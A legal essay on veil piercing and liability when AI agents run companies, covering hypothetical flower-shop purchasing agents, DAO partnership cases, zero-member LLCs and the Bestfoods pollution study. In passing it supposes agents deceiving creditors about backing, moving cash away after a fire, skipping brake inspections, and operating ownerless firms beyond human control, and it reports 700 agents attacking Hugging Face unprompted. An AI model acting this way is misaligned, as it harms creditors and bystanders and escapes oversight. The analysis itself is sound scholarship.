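Thompson (1991) made the first large count of veil-piercing cases in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40.18% of 1,583 decisions up to 1985. None of the successful claims was against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Courts pierced most often when a company had a single individual shareholder, in almost half of those cases.

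Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil in 41.98% of 779 contract cases but only 30.97% of 226 tort cases. Most writers had expected tort claimants to do better, because contract creditors can ask for a deposit or refuse to deal. He argues that judges start by presuming limited liability and then look for bad behaviour towards the claimant, which is easier to find if the claimant had dealt with the company. Courts pierced 94% of the time when they found that an owner or company had misled someone about its finances or about who would pay. They pierced 73% of the time when they found too little capital, but they mentioned undercapitalisation in only nine of the 70 tort cases where they pierced.

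Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, as people had originally expected, and that fraud claims succeeded most often. The overall success rate was 48.51% of 2,908 cases, according to *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons that also reports a rate of 31.86% from a study by the law professor John Matheson. Oh and Thompson may disagree about torts partly because they classified cases differently. Oh treated fraud as a separate category, while Thompson counted misleading statements made during a bargain as contract cases. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because contract claims still succeeded more often than tort claims in Thompson's sample, by 34% to 27%, after he removed those cases.

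These percentages don't measure a victim's chance of reaching an owner's money, because the studies count only published court decisions. They leave out owners who settled because their bank records were damaging, and victims who never sued because a lawyer told them the company had only $5,000. Omitting the settlements makes piercing look rarer than it is, while omitting the claims never filed makes it look more common, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Thompson thought comparisons between types of case were still useful, partly because the overall rate hardly changed between decades or between trial and appeal courts.

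In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined only successful claims, more than 300 from a period of almost four years. In about three-quarters, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or had improperly taken assets out of the company. The study cannot show how often claims fail, but it does suggest that an owner who keeps honest accounts, tells creditors the truth and does not improperly take the company's assets has avoided the usual reasons for piercing, even if the company has hardly any money.

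### Fifty companies with $5,000 each

Suppose a chain of fifty flower shops forms fifty companies, each to do the buying for one shop. Each company gets $5,000 and one AI purchasing agent. The chain's staff set up all the agents with the same instructions, and software keeps the books.

One of the agents then causes a loss of $400,000. In one version, it orders $400,000 of cut flowers on credit when the shop needed $40,000 worth, and most of them wilt before anyone can resell them. In the other, it saves money by buying uncertified batteries for the delivery bikes. The batteries catch fire in a rented storeroom and burn down the workshop next door. A court finds the buying company negligent because it had set no safety rules for purchases. In both versions, the buying company is liable for $400,000 but has only $5,000.

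The usual factors point in both directions:

| Factor | Evidence against the chain | The chain's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $5,000 behind an agent able to order $400,000 of goods | Polan put in nothing, and each of these companies received something |
| Formalities | No human reads the minutes | The minutes, accounts and filings are complete |
| Funds | The chain's software can move money between all fifty accounts | Each company has its own account and pays its own bills |
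| Operations | The same staff and instructions govern every agent | Related companies often share staff and services |
| Purpose | One company could do all the buying | Limiting risk is a lawful reason to form a company |

The flower supplier would rely on the first row. It could cite a 1957 Californian case, summarised in *Corporations* (Clum, 1957), in which a company paid a seller for eight cars with cheques that bounced. The court made the people behind the company pay, because the company's capital was totally inadequate for its volume of business and it had issued no stock.

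The chain would answer that the supplier chose to give credit to a company it knew nothing about. In West Virginia, a creditor that could reasonably have been expected to investigate may bear the risk of whatever it would have found. The rule was written with banks in mind, and Chapman treated it as optional and refused to apply it to Kinney. With AI agents, the rule may apply to more creditors. A wholesaler taking hundreds of small orders by telephone could not investigate every customer, but its AI agent could ask each new one for a bank reference or a deposit before confirming the sale. If that becomes normal, a supplier that skips it will get less sympathy.

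The supplier's case would be much stronger if the purchasing agent had misled it. The Californian car dealer had been assured that a particular man was backing the buyer. An AI agent trying to get credit might falsely write, without being told to, that the chain stands behind all its orders. That would be the kind of misrepresentation that nearly always led to piercing in Thompson's sample. The chain could object that it never made or approved the statement, but its staff wrote the agent's instructions and could have forbidden any mention of the chain's credit.

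The owner of the burned workshop had no chance to ask for a deposit. Under Keating's reasoning, the chain should pay, because it could afford insurance and chose instead to put $5,000 behind each agent. The chain would reply that Keating was concerned with liabilities that are certain to arise, as when a taxi fleet eventually hits somebody, and that few purchasing agents will start a fire.

A court that followed the 1966 majority would leave the problem to the legislature. The argument for doing so is weaker here in one respect, because the taxi companies had bought the insurance the legislature required, while the chain cannot claim to have met a minimum when no general law sets one for purchasing agents. But judges who would not add to an existing requirement are unlikely to create a new one themselves.

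In California, the workshop's owner would have to show that the chain took an active part in the company's affairs as well as giving it too little capital. The staff who set up the agents are good evidence of that. The evidence would be thinner if another AI system had formed the companies and written the instructions, so an owner may become safer from piercing by doing less. (Piercing is unnecessary if the chain was itself careless.)

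On these facts the supplier would probably lose in most states unless the agent had deceived it. The workshop's owner would have a reasonable chance of winning in California and a poor one in New York.

Treating the fifty companies as one business would partly help both of them. Together the companies started with $250,000, so even if none of it had been spent, $150,000 of the loss would remain unpaid. But the chain, unlike Carlton, is itself a company. It configured the agents, controls their accounts and takes the flowers, so it looks much like Terminal in *Mangan*. A New York court might therefore include the chain in the enterprise and make it pay the whole $400,000, while the chain's own shareholders would still owe nothing. This is probably the workshop owner's best argument in New York. It depends on finding a business behind the shell company, and some companies may have no owner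 at all.

### Money that has already left

A creditor may also be able to recover money the company gave away. Walkovszky's lawyer had claimed that the owners were milking the cab companies. Fuld called this too vague and premature, because Walkovszky had to win a judgment against the company before he could sue over dividends or property it had wrongly distributed. But under the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, which most states have adopted in its present or an earlier form, a person counts as a creditor even before a court has ruled on the claim.

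The Act has two main grounds for undoing a transfer. The first is that the company made it with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud a creditor, which courts usually infer from circumstances such as a payment to an insider just after someone threatened to sue. The second, which requires no bad intent, is that the company did not get reasonably equivalent value in return and either had unreasonably small assets left for its business or could not pay its debts. Creditors generally have four years to sue.

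Suppose the buying company earned $60,000 in commissions from growers in the year before the fire, and every night the chain's software moved any balance above $5,000 to the chain. The company gets nothing in return for a dividend, so the workshop's owner could try to recover the $60,000 by showing that $5,000 was unreasonably little for a company buying on this scale. That is close to the question on which Keating and the majority disagreed, but if the chain loses here, it only has to return what it took and does not become liable for the other $335,000.

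The supplier could use the same rule if the chain's shops had sold $40,000 of the flowers and never paid the buying company for them. The buying company would then have given its own flowers to its owner for nothing while it owed the supplier for all of them.

The second ground may be especially useful when software moves the money. If an agent told to protect the chain's cash emptied the account ten minutes after the fire alarm, the neighbour could struggle to prove that any person intended to cheat them. It is similarly hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. Under the second ground, the neighbour needs only the bank records and evidence of what the company owed and owned.

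These rules cannot recover money the company never had. If the chain has each company charge the shops only what it paid and earn no commissions, there will be no profits to take out, and the workshop's owner can claim only the original $5,000.

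## Organizations run by code: the Ooki DAO and the company with no members

The owner of the burned workshop could look for a flower-shop chain behind the $5,000 company, but some businesses run by software seem to have nobody behind them. A group of people may run one without forming a company, and American courts have been willing to treat them as partners who are personally liable for its debts. Or someone may form a company, put a program in charge and leave, so that a victim can find no owner to sue.

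### A trading platform handed to its users

The Ooki DAO began as bZeroX, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners are called members. From 2019, bZeroX operated the bZx Protocol, software that let people borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company collected fees from users and held digital keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move funds.

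In August 2021 the founders gave control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that holds funds and makes decisions by votes recorded in blockchain software. Holders of its digital token, BZRX, could propose and vote on changes to the software, new hires or payments from the treasury. bZeroX then dissolved. Kistner had said on a public call that if regulators asked the business to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

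Trading and fees continued as before. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading, sued the DAO for operating without registration and failing to check its customers' identities. Bean and Kistner settled with the CFTC separately. The DAO never appeared in court, so it lost by default. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered it to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and to shut down its website.

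The judge, William Orrick, first had to decide whether the DAO could be sued. The statute applies to any "person", which includes an association, and he held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's theory that people joined the group by voting their tokens. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out that the court may not have meant to define who is liable as a member. It did not need to, because the CFTC had sued the group and not the individual voters.

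### How token holders can become partners

In November 2021 a developer for the DAO opened a fake email attachment, and a thief used his keys to take about $55 million of cryptocurrency from the platform's customers. The DAO offered the victims "debt tokens" that it would gradually buy back, but the customers alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen customers, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued for negligence, seeking money from the token holders themselves.

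In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be, unless they form a company or similar entity. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California held that the token holders could be partners under this rule, because they could vote on how to run the business and on paying themselves from the treasury. The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. Judge Larry Burns replied that they had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC, and he quoted Kistner's remark about regulators.

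Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole debt from any one of them. That partner must then try to recover the others' portions from them. If the customers won $1.7 million and could find only one token holder with money, that person could owe all of it, even if their tokens had cost $500.

Bean and Kistner also argued that the customers had given no grounds for piercing the veil of their LLCs. Burns answered that the customers were suing Bean and Kistner as partners in the DAO, not as owners of those companies. The customers therefore did not need the kind of evidence about mixed funds and missing records that Walkovszky had to look for.

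The rule on pure economic loss did not bar the plaintiffs' claims either. Burns applied the test from the 1979 case about the restaurant and its builder, and found a special relationship because the platform existed to serve these customers and three earlier thefts had made another one foreseeable. He also held that the terms of use did not bind them. Those terms were behind a small link at the bottom of the homepage, below at least eighteen others. PocketOS would have a harder time because it had agreed to its suppliers' terms.

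The most direct attempt to blame the software came in a case about Lido, which pools customers' cryptocurrency and uses it as a deposit to earn rewards for verifying transactions. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens, sold them at a loss and sued because nobody had registered them as securities. A company called Dolphin CL argued in court that Lido was only a set of programs that nobody owned or operated. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Samuels alleged that Lido had a treasury, took votes and had hired more than 70 people, and Judge Vince Chhabria called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

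That answer works less well for a DAO run by AI agents. If agents did the hiring and spending, and the token holders had no votes, a claimant would have trouble showing that the holders ran a business together. California courts treat some right to take part in management as almost essential to a partnership. But they also presume that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, so holders who received profits could still be liable.

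### Who counts as a partner

Burns treated everyone who held a BZRX token as a partner. Samuels argued for a narrower group, the holders with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running Lido, and Chhabria let the case continue on that basis.

Three investment firms therefore remained in the Lido case. Paradigm had bought 10% of the tokens and, according to the complaint, guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. The court dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged little more than that it had bought tokens and that one of its founders had praised Lido. Under Burns's approach, buying the tokens would probably have been enough to keep Robot Ventures in the case.

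In the bZx case, Kistner and two investment companies remained as defendants, although both companies denied ever holding the tokens. The court dismissed the claims against Bean, at least temporarily, because he had too little connection with California. It also dismissed those against bZeroX, which no longer existed when the theft happened. It dismissed those against Leveragebox, the founders' other LLC, because the customers had not alleged that it held tokens or shared in the profits or management, though they said it was operating the trading site at the time. Leveragebox might still have been liable for its own carelessness, but the customers had sued it only as a partner.

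The narrower test seems better to me. It reaches people who could have demanded better security and spares someone who bought $50 of tokens as a gamble. The broader test can even reach the victims, since a customer who held a few tokens would be a partner in the business that lost the money. But the narrower test gives large investors a reason to vote less and ask fewer questions.

Neither ruling is final. Both judges were deciding whether the claims could go forward, so they assumed the alleged facts were true. DL News notes that the Lido ruling does not set a precedent and that the investors could still turn out not to be partners. No later decision on that question appears to have been published in either case.

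The same reasoning could apply to a much smaller business. Suppose three friends each put $2,000 into an AI agent that imports and sells phone chargers, and agree to split the profits. A defective charger starts a fire that does $300,000 of damage to a neighbour's flat. If the friends never formed a company, they are probably partners, and each could owe the full $300,000. If they had formed an LLC first, they would probably have lost only the $6,000 they had invested, unless one of them had been personally careless. The agent's choice of chargers doesn't change either outcome.

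### Registering a DAO

A DAO can avoid partnership liability by registering. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as states that limit liability for DAOs. Wyoming's 2021 statute makes a registered DAO a type of LLC. The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022.

| Type of DAO | Who must be named | Who owes its debts |
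|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Nobody | The group, and each partner personally |
| Registered in Wyoming | The person who files the papers and a local agent who can receive lawsuits | The DAO |
| Registered in the Marshall Islands | A local agent and, to the authorities, people with a large share of the votes (generally a quarter or more) | The DAO |

The Marshall Islands asks for more names, which could help a victim find someone who was personally careless, but being listed does not by itself make a holder liable for the DAO's debts. Neither law requires a DAO to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance. If the bZx DAO had registered in Wyoming, the customers would have had an address at which to serve their lawsuit, but probably no claim against token holders who had not been careless themselves.

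Wyoming requires the software that helps manage a DAO to be updatable, so someone who is still monitoring a dangerous program can fix it.

### Bayern's company without members

These statutes assume that a DAO has members. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed doing without them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software able to hold its own cryptocurrency could also have its own company. His later essay *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes four steps:

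1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs how it is run, which says that the LLC will do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts and go to court. Legally, the program remains a tool, but its decisions now count as the company's, and no human inside the company can overrule them. The program would not have to be very intelligent. Bayern suggests that one for trading cloud-computing services would do, as long as the company had some way to hire a lawyer. Otherwise, anyone who sued the company could win by default, as the CFTC did against Ooki.

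The fourth step is the doubtful one, because under LLC statutes a company that loses its last member must generally find another or close. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but this rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. New York gives the last member's legal representative 180 days to continue the company, or any other period the operating agreement sets, so a founder might try setting a period of 500 years. Virginia's statute mentions an LLC that "has no members as of the commencement of its existence" and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member.

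Matthew Scherer, a persistent critic of Bayern, argues that courts would not accept this. New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so he thinks an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. He also points out that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that the legislature expected managers to be human.

Bayern replies that a definition does not override the specific rules on losing the last member, which allow an LLC to exist for a time without members. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires". Companies have managed other companies for decades, and nobody thinks the pronouns "him or her" prevent this.

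I think Bayern is right about the definitions, but Scherer's broader point about what the legislatures intended is harder to answer. A grace period exists so that an heir or a buyer can take over. A judge could reasonably hold that 500 years with no plan to find a new member is not a grace period. Virginia's wording could similarly describe a new company waiting for its first member. No court appears to have decided the question.

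Bayern offers other methods in case he is wrong. The founder could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. Each would always have a member, but no human would control either. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to agree before anything changes. Eleven refusals would block any proposal, and the founder could pay 20 of the strangers to promise to vote no. In a 2019 post for the University of Oxford's law blogs, Bayern asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who have no power.

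A court can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but normally only if a member asks, and judges seldom grant the request. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders might never discover the arrangement. Bayern adds that the arrangement would need only one permissive state, because courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal organization.

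### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, largely accepted that Bayern's method would work and was alarmed by it. LoPucki expected companies controlled by programs to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The threat of prison does not deter a program as it does a human fraudster, and a fine takes only what the company owns. A court can normally punish managers who disobey its order to stop doing something, but a company controlled by a program has no managers.

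A state could ban companies of this kind, but LoPucki thought competition between states would defeat the ban. States earn fees from the companies they register, and they compete to offer attractive rules. A program could form its company in a state without the ban, or move an existing one there, and the state with the ban would lose the fees. Many scholars think this competition is healthy, and the law professor Roberta Romano called it "the genius of American corporate law". LoPucki added that American states generally do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones to refuse.

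Bayern answers that his companies would still be subject to outside regulation and that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on. He is right about the first point, and it limits LoPucki's argument about competition. A state may have to accept another state's rules on who can be a member, but it can decide what a business must do before selling to its residents. It could require any company that rents out scooters to carry insurance, wherever the company was formed and whoever runs it. Congress could also set a national rule. Either rule would be much harder to enforce against an online business that takes payment in cryptocurrency and has no premises, the kind of company that most worried LoPucki.

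Another objection is that criminals already hide behind shell companies with hired directors, so a company with no members would add little. That was more persuasive in 2018, when a program could not have run a complicated fraud by itself. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without instructions from anyone. They ran on OpenAI's computers, but a company with no members could rent its own. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes requiring companies run by AI to have identifiable human owners.

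Nobody is publicly known to have put an AI agent in charge of a company with no members, though such an arrangement is designed to be secret. Kolt describes the startup whose founder left the work to agents as "non-hypothetical" but does not name a company, and the founder could still be sued. The best-documented experiment, Anthropic's Project Vend, was much smaller. For about a month in 2025, one of Anthropic's models ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. People restocked the shelves. The shop was not a separate company, so Anthropic would have had to answer for any serious harm.

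### What the founder still owes

Suppose a founder puts $30,000 into an LLC whose AI agent rents out electric scooters, hires mechanics online and pays the bills. She then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. To save money, the agent stops having the brakes inspected. A rider is badly hurt and wins $600,000 from the company, which has only the original $30,000.

Veil piercing is a poor fit because the company has no owners. The rider would have to show that the founder still controlled the company. If she kept a password that let her rewrite the program or empty the account, a court might well treat her as the de facto owner. If she kept no such access, the rider would probably lose this argument.

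The rider's better claim is that the founder herself was careless, because withdrawing from the company does not undo what she did before she left. If she told the agent to keep costs as low as possible and set no rule about inspections, a jury could easily find her negligent. In California, she could not argue in her defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, because she had "used" it. The rule on pure economic loss would not apply because the rider was physically injured.

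This claim weakens with time. If the accident happens six years later, after the agent has replaced the scooters, the mechanics and the AI model it runs on, the founder can argue that her original instructions did little to cause it. An owner who had stayed might be careless for ignoring six years of complaints, but a founder who has left may have no duty to read them.

People who fund the company are usually less likely to be liable than the founder. A bank that lends it $50,000 and has no say in the business would not normally owe the rider anything, but a lender who tells the agent which repairs to skip could be liable for that decision.

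Anyone who wants to profit from the company takes a larger risk. It has no members to receive dividends, so the founder would need a contract to take money out, such as a licence for the software. Suppose she charges the company $100,000 a year for a licence worth $5,000. If this leaves the company with unreasonably little money for its business, the rider could use the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act to recover the excess of $95,000 a year for up to four years, or $380,000 in total. With the company's own $30,000, the rider would have $410,000, which is still $190,000 short.

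If the founder takes a share of the profits and keeps a say in the business, the rider could argue that the founder and the LLC are partners. Chhabria noted in the Lido case that a company can be a partner. A partner would owe the whole $600,000. The founder could reply that her share was only payment for the licence, which does not create a presumption of partnership.

The arrangement therefore protects founders best when they give up both control and income, and few people start a business on those terms. Some might, including LoPucki's criminals and enthusiasts who just want to see a program run a company. Others could profit indirectly, such as by holding a cryptocurrency that rises in price when the company does well.

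A supplier who sold the company scooters on credit would have a weaker claim than the rider, because the supplier's loss is purely economic and the founder never promised to pay. But if the founder had written sensible inspection rules, kept no password and taken no money, even the rider would probably collect only $30,000 and bear the other $570,000 herself.

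## What a stronger liability shield did to safety: United States v Bestfoods

If the founder of the scooter company can lose only the $30,000 she put in, she has less reason to pay for good brakes. Economists have long predicted that limited liability makes owners less careful, but the prediction is hard to test because nearly every company has the same protection. The US Supreme Court unintentionally created a test in 1998, when its Bestfoods decision gave parent companies much more protection from liability for their subsidiaries' pollution in some parts of the country and changed little in others.

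### Two ways to reach a parent company

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) was about a contaminated chemical plant in Michigan. The plant's former operator, Ott Chemical, was defunct, so the federal government sued Ott's parent, CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods), for the cleanup costs. It sued under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund), which charges those costs to anyone who "owned or operated" a site when the waste was dumped.

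The trial judge held CPC liable, mainly because it had chosen Ott's directors and filled Ott's management with its own people. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough. A parent is liable for what its subsidiary did only if a court can pierce the corporate veil, under tests like those in the New York taxi case. But a parent that ran the plant itself is liable as an operator, even if the veil can't be pierced. An operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution".

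This second route does not weaken limited liability, because the parent is liable for its own conduct. Liability depends on how closely the parent was involved with the plant, and its control over the subsidiary's board is largely irrelevant. The justices gave three examples of how a parent could be an operator. It might run the plant in a joint venture with the subsidiary. A manager who works for both companies might run the plant on the parent's behalf, though courts presume such a manager acts for the subsidiary. Or someone with "no hat to wear but the parent's hat" might direct work at the plant.

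CPC had employed a man who might fit the last description, so the case went back to the trial court. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) reports that, as CPC's environmental affairs director, he advised Ott to delay spending on pollution controls and not to tell regulators about a costly treatment option. But he never visited the plant, and Ott did not follow his advice. The judge decided that his work was only the normal oversight a parent company gives a subsidiary.

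### A parent that runs the agent

Suppose a chemicals distributor uses an AI agent to decide which chemicals to ship together and where to store them. It puts the agent in a subsidiary with $500,000 and no employees. One bad decision could start a fire that does $10 million of damage to the neighbours' property.

CERCLA would not cover the fire. As with the flower-shop chain, the neighbours could sue the distributor for negligence if its own staff set the agent up carelessly. But an operator under CERCLA generally has to pay even if it was careful. If a legislature made the "operators" of AI agents liable in the same way, courts would probably look to *Bestfoods* and the later rulings that Cannon and Michaels collected.

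| What the distributor does | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the agent's budget and reads monthly reports | A parent controlled its subsidiary's capital spending | Oversight |
| Specifies the deliveries it wants, while the subsidiary's own staff run the agent | CPC gave Ott detailed product specifications, and a CPC employee advised on temperature and pressure | Oversight |
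| Has its own engineer write the agent's safety rules and approve exceptions | In *Kayser-Roth*, a parent's officer chose the contaminating chemical and played a central role in compliance | Operation |

The second row would seldom describe a company run by AI. CPC escaped liability for its specifications partly because Ott's employees ran the process and Ott's managers had authorized it. The distributor's subsidiary has no employees, so the only human directing the agent is the distributor's engineer. The distributor therefore looks much more like an operator than CPC did.

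The distributor has two fairly easy ways to improve its position. It could make the engineer an officer of the subsidiary, so that courts would presume the engineer was acting for the subsidiary, or it could have the engineer configure the agent once and then leave it alone. Operator liability under CERCLA depends on who operated the site at the time of the disposal, and someone who wrote instructions two years before a fire may not have been operating anything when it started. The distributor could still be liable for careless instructions, but it would have a reason to stop supervising an agent that needs supervision.

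### What the plants did after the ruling

Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. Seven, whose states include California, New York and Florida, held a parent liable if it actually controlled the subsidiary, or in some of these courts if it merely could have. Four others required veil piercing. *Bestfoods* therefore greatly strengthened parents' protection in the first group of states.

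Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure how the protection affected pollution. They used the annual reports that industrial plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency, which list the pounds of each toxic chemical released into the ground, air and water. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half of the observations came from the states where the law had changed most.

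The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If new technology reduced pollution everywhere in the late 1990s, both groups would show the fall and the comparison would cancel it out. The study also compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemical, so a parent's money troubles or a new rule about one chemical should not explain the results.

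In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases into the ground rose by about 5–9% at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the other plants. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals. Plants with no parent company, which the ruling could not have affected, showed no increase, which makes a local economic boom a less likely explanation. Air and water pollution, which Superfund seldom deals with, did not clearly change.

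Akey and Appel then looked for the reason. They found no evidence that the plants were producing more or employing more people. But the plants became 15–17% less likely to report changing their production process to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, did not decline. Most of the effect came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, as the theory predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The effect was also concentrated among parents that were themselves close to financial distress.

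The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Most records show no ground pollution, and plants reported process changes in only about 5% of records, so the fall in those changes is less than one percentage point. The ruling also affected the comparison group somewhat. *Bestfoods* overruled one of the four courts that had required veil piercing, and the justices found that court's rule too narrow. Parent companies in those states may have become slightly more careful, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the effect of extra protection alone.

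A later ruling is a useful check because it moved liability in the opposite direction. In 2008 a federal court made it harder to escape some cleanup duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for a bankrupt polluter's lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that the affected companies' borrowing costs rose and their pollution fell.

The study is good evidence that companies respond to liability rules, but it is a poor guide to how large the response would be for AI agents. The effect could be smaller for AI because a company whose agent starts a fire will hear about it the same day and may lose customers, whereas chemical waste may stay in the ground for decades before anyone has to pay for it. It could also be larger, because environmental regulators were already inspecting these plants under other laws, and few agents face anything comparable.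 A business can also transfer an agent to a new subsidiary in an afternoon, while a plant is hard to move. Nobody can repeat the study for AI agents yet, because their owners do not have to file yearly reports of accidents. Akey and Appel did not try to work out whether the ruling did more harm than good overall, and protecting parent companies may encourage useful investment.

### Why a poor company skips the safeguard

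Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, had worked out the theory behind these results. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as though it were a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose more than they have. In the notation of his later work, the yearly cost of a risky activity to the person who runs it is

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where x is what they spend on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, y is what they own and h is the harm. The cost to everyone together is x + p(x) × h. The two differ whenever y is smaller than h.

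Suppose the distributor's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing the $10 million fire, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would reduce the chance to 5%.

| Who bears the loss | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who must pay the whole $10 million | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| A company worth $500,000 | $50,000 | $225,000 |

The safeguard reduces the first owner's expected losses by $500,000, so it is well worth $200,000. It reduces the small company's by only $25,000, so the company skips it. (Paying for the safeguard would also leave the company with less to lose, but this changes the figures too little to matter.)

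The company may also run an agent that should not be run, because its average harm exceeds its earnings. If the agent earns $100,000 a year, the company gains $50,000 on average, while the neighbours and the company together lose $900,000.

Under strict liability, the safeguard would be worth buying only if the company had at least $4 million at stake, because 5% of $4 million is $200,000. Under negligence, $2 million would be enough. If a court would regard the safeguard as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing after a fire, so it avoids the whole 10% chance of losing its assets instead of half of it. Shavell made this point generally, and it matters for bills that would make AI developers pay even when they were careful. Strict liability would help the victims of careful companies, but it would give a company worth $3 million less reason to be careful than negligence does.

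Bankruptcy often costs an ordinary company its trained staff and good reputation as well as its money, but a company run by AI may have no staff or reputation to lose. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the distributor can form another one the next day and run a copy of the same agent.

### Minimum capital

The obvious remedy is to make the subsidiary hold more money, since with $4 million it would buy the safeguard even under strict liability. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such a rule also shuts out people who ought to be in business. Two founders might have an agent worth $900,000 a year to them and their customers, more than the $700,000 it costs with the safeguard, but they couldn't run it if they didn't have $4 million. He therefore finds that the best minimum is lower than the harm a company might cause.

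That conclusion depends on his assumption that care makes accidents rarer. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed the model so that care makes accidents smaller, and found that it could be best to altogether exclude people who cannot pay. Many safeguards for AI agents also make accidents smaller rather than rarer. A spending limit, for example, caps the bill when an agent orders too many strawberries, but does not prevent the mistake.

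Customers need this protection less, because a customer who understands the risk can demand a lower price or go elsewhere. The neighbours of a chemical store can do neither. Shavell concludes that minimum asset requirements are undesirable when the victims are the company's own customers. A capital rule for AI companies might therefore apply only to agents that can injure strangers, and it would have to stop the owner from taking the money out every night, as the flower-shop chain did.

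### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets the two founders operate without having $4 million. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, $10 million of cover for the agent would cost $1 million a year without the safeguard and $500,000 with it. An owner who must pay for the whole fire would save the same $500,000, so the company would buy the safeguard. It would also have to give up an agent that earns only $100,000.

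The company will not buy this insurance voluntarily. It has only $500,000 to protect, so 95% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the neighbours. A legislature would have to require it, as states do for drivers.

The premium falls only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there. Shavell noted that insurers can easily check for a safety device but find it hard to check how carefully people behave. If the insurer can't tell, the company pays the same premium with or without the safeguard, so it skips the safeguard, and it has less of its own money at stake than it would uninsured. In that case compulsory insurance may be worse than a capital requirement. An insurer could test whether an agent's software blocks large orders, but it would have more trouble checking whether anyone reads the agent's warnings or whether a recent model update made the agent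 more reckless.

In 2026 some insurers were trying to avoid these risks while others were starting to sell cover for them. Verisk drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. Since January it has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies, which would normally pay for a fire. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

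One of the sellers, Armilla, is a Canadian start-up that arranges cover through Lloyd's of London against AI tools performing worse than they did when it assessed them. Such a policy would be of limited use to the distributor, whose agent always had a 10% chance of causing a fire. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. That is close to what Shavell's argument requires, because the insurer can see what it is insuring. But insurers have few past accidents to estimate risk from, and thousands of businesses may use the same model. If it fails, they could all make claims in the same week, so an insurer might reasonably refuse to cover them all.

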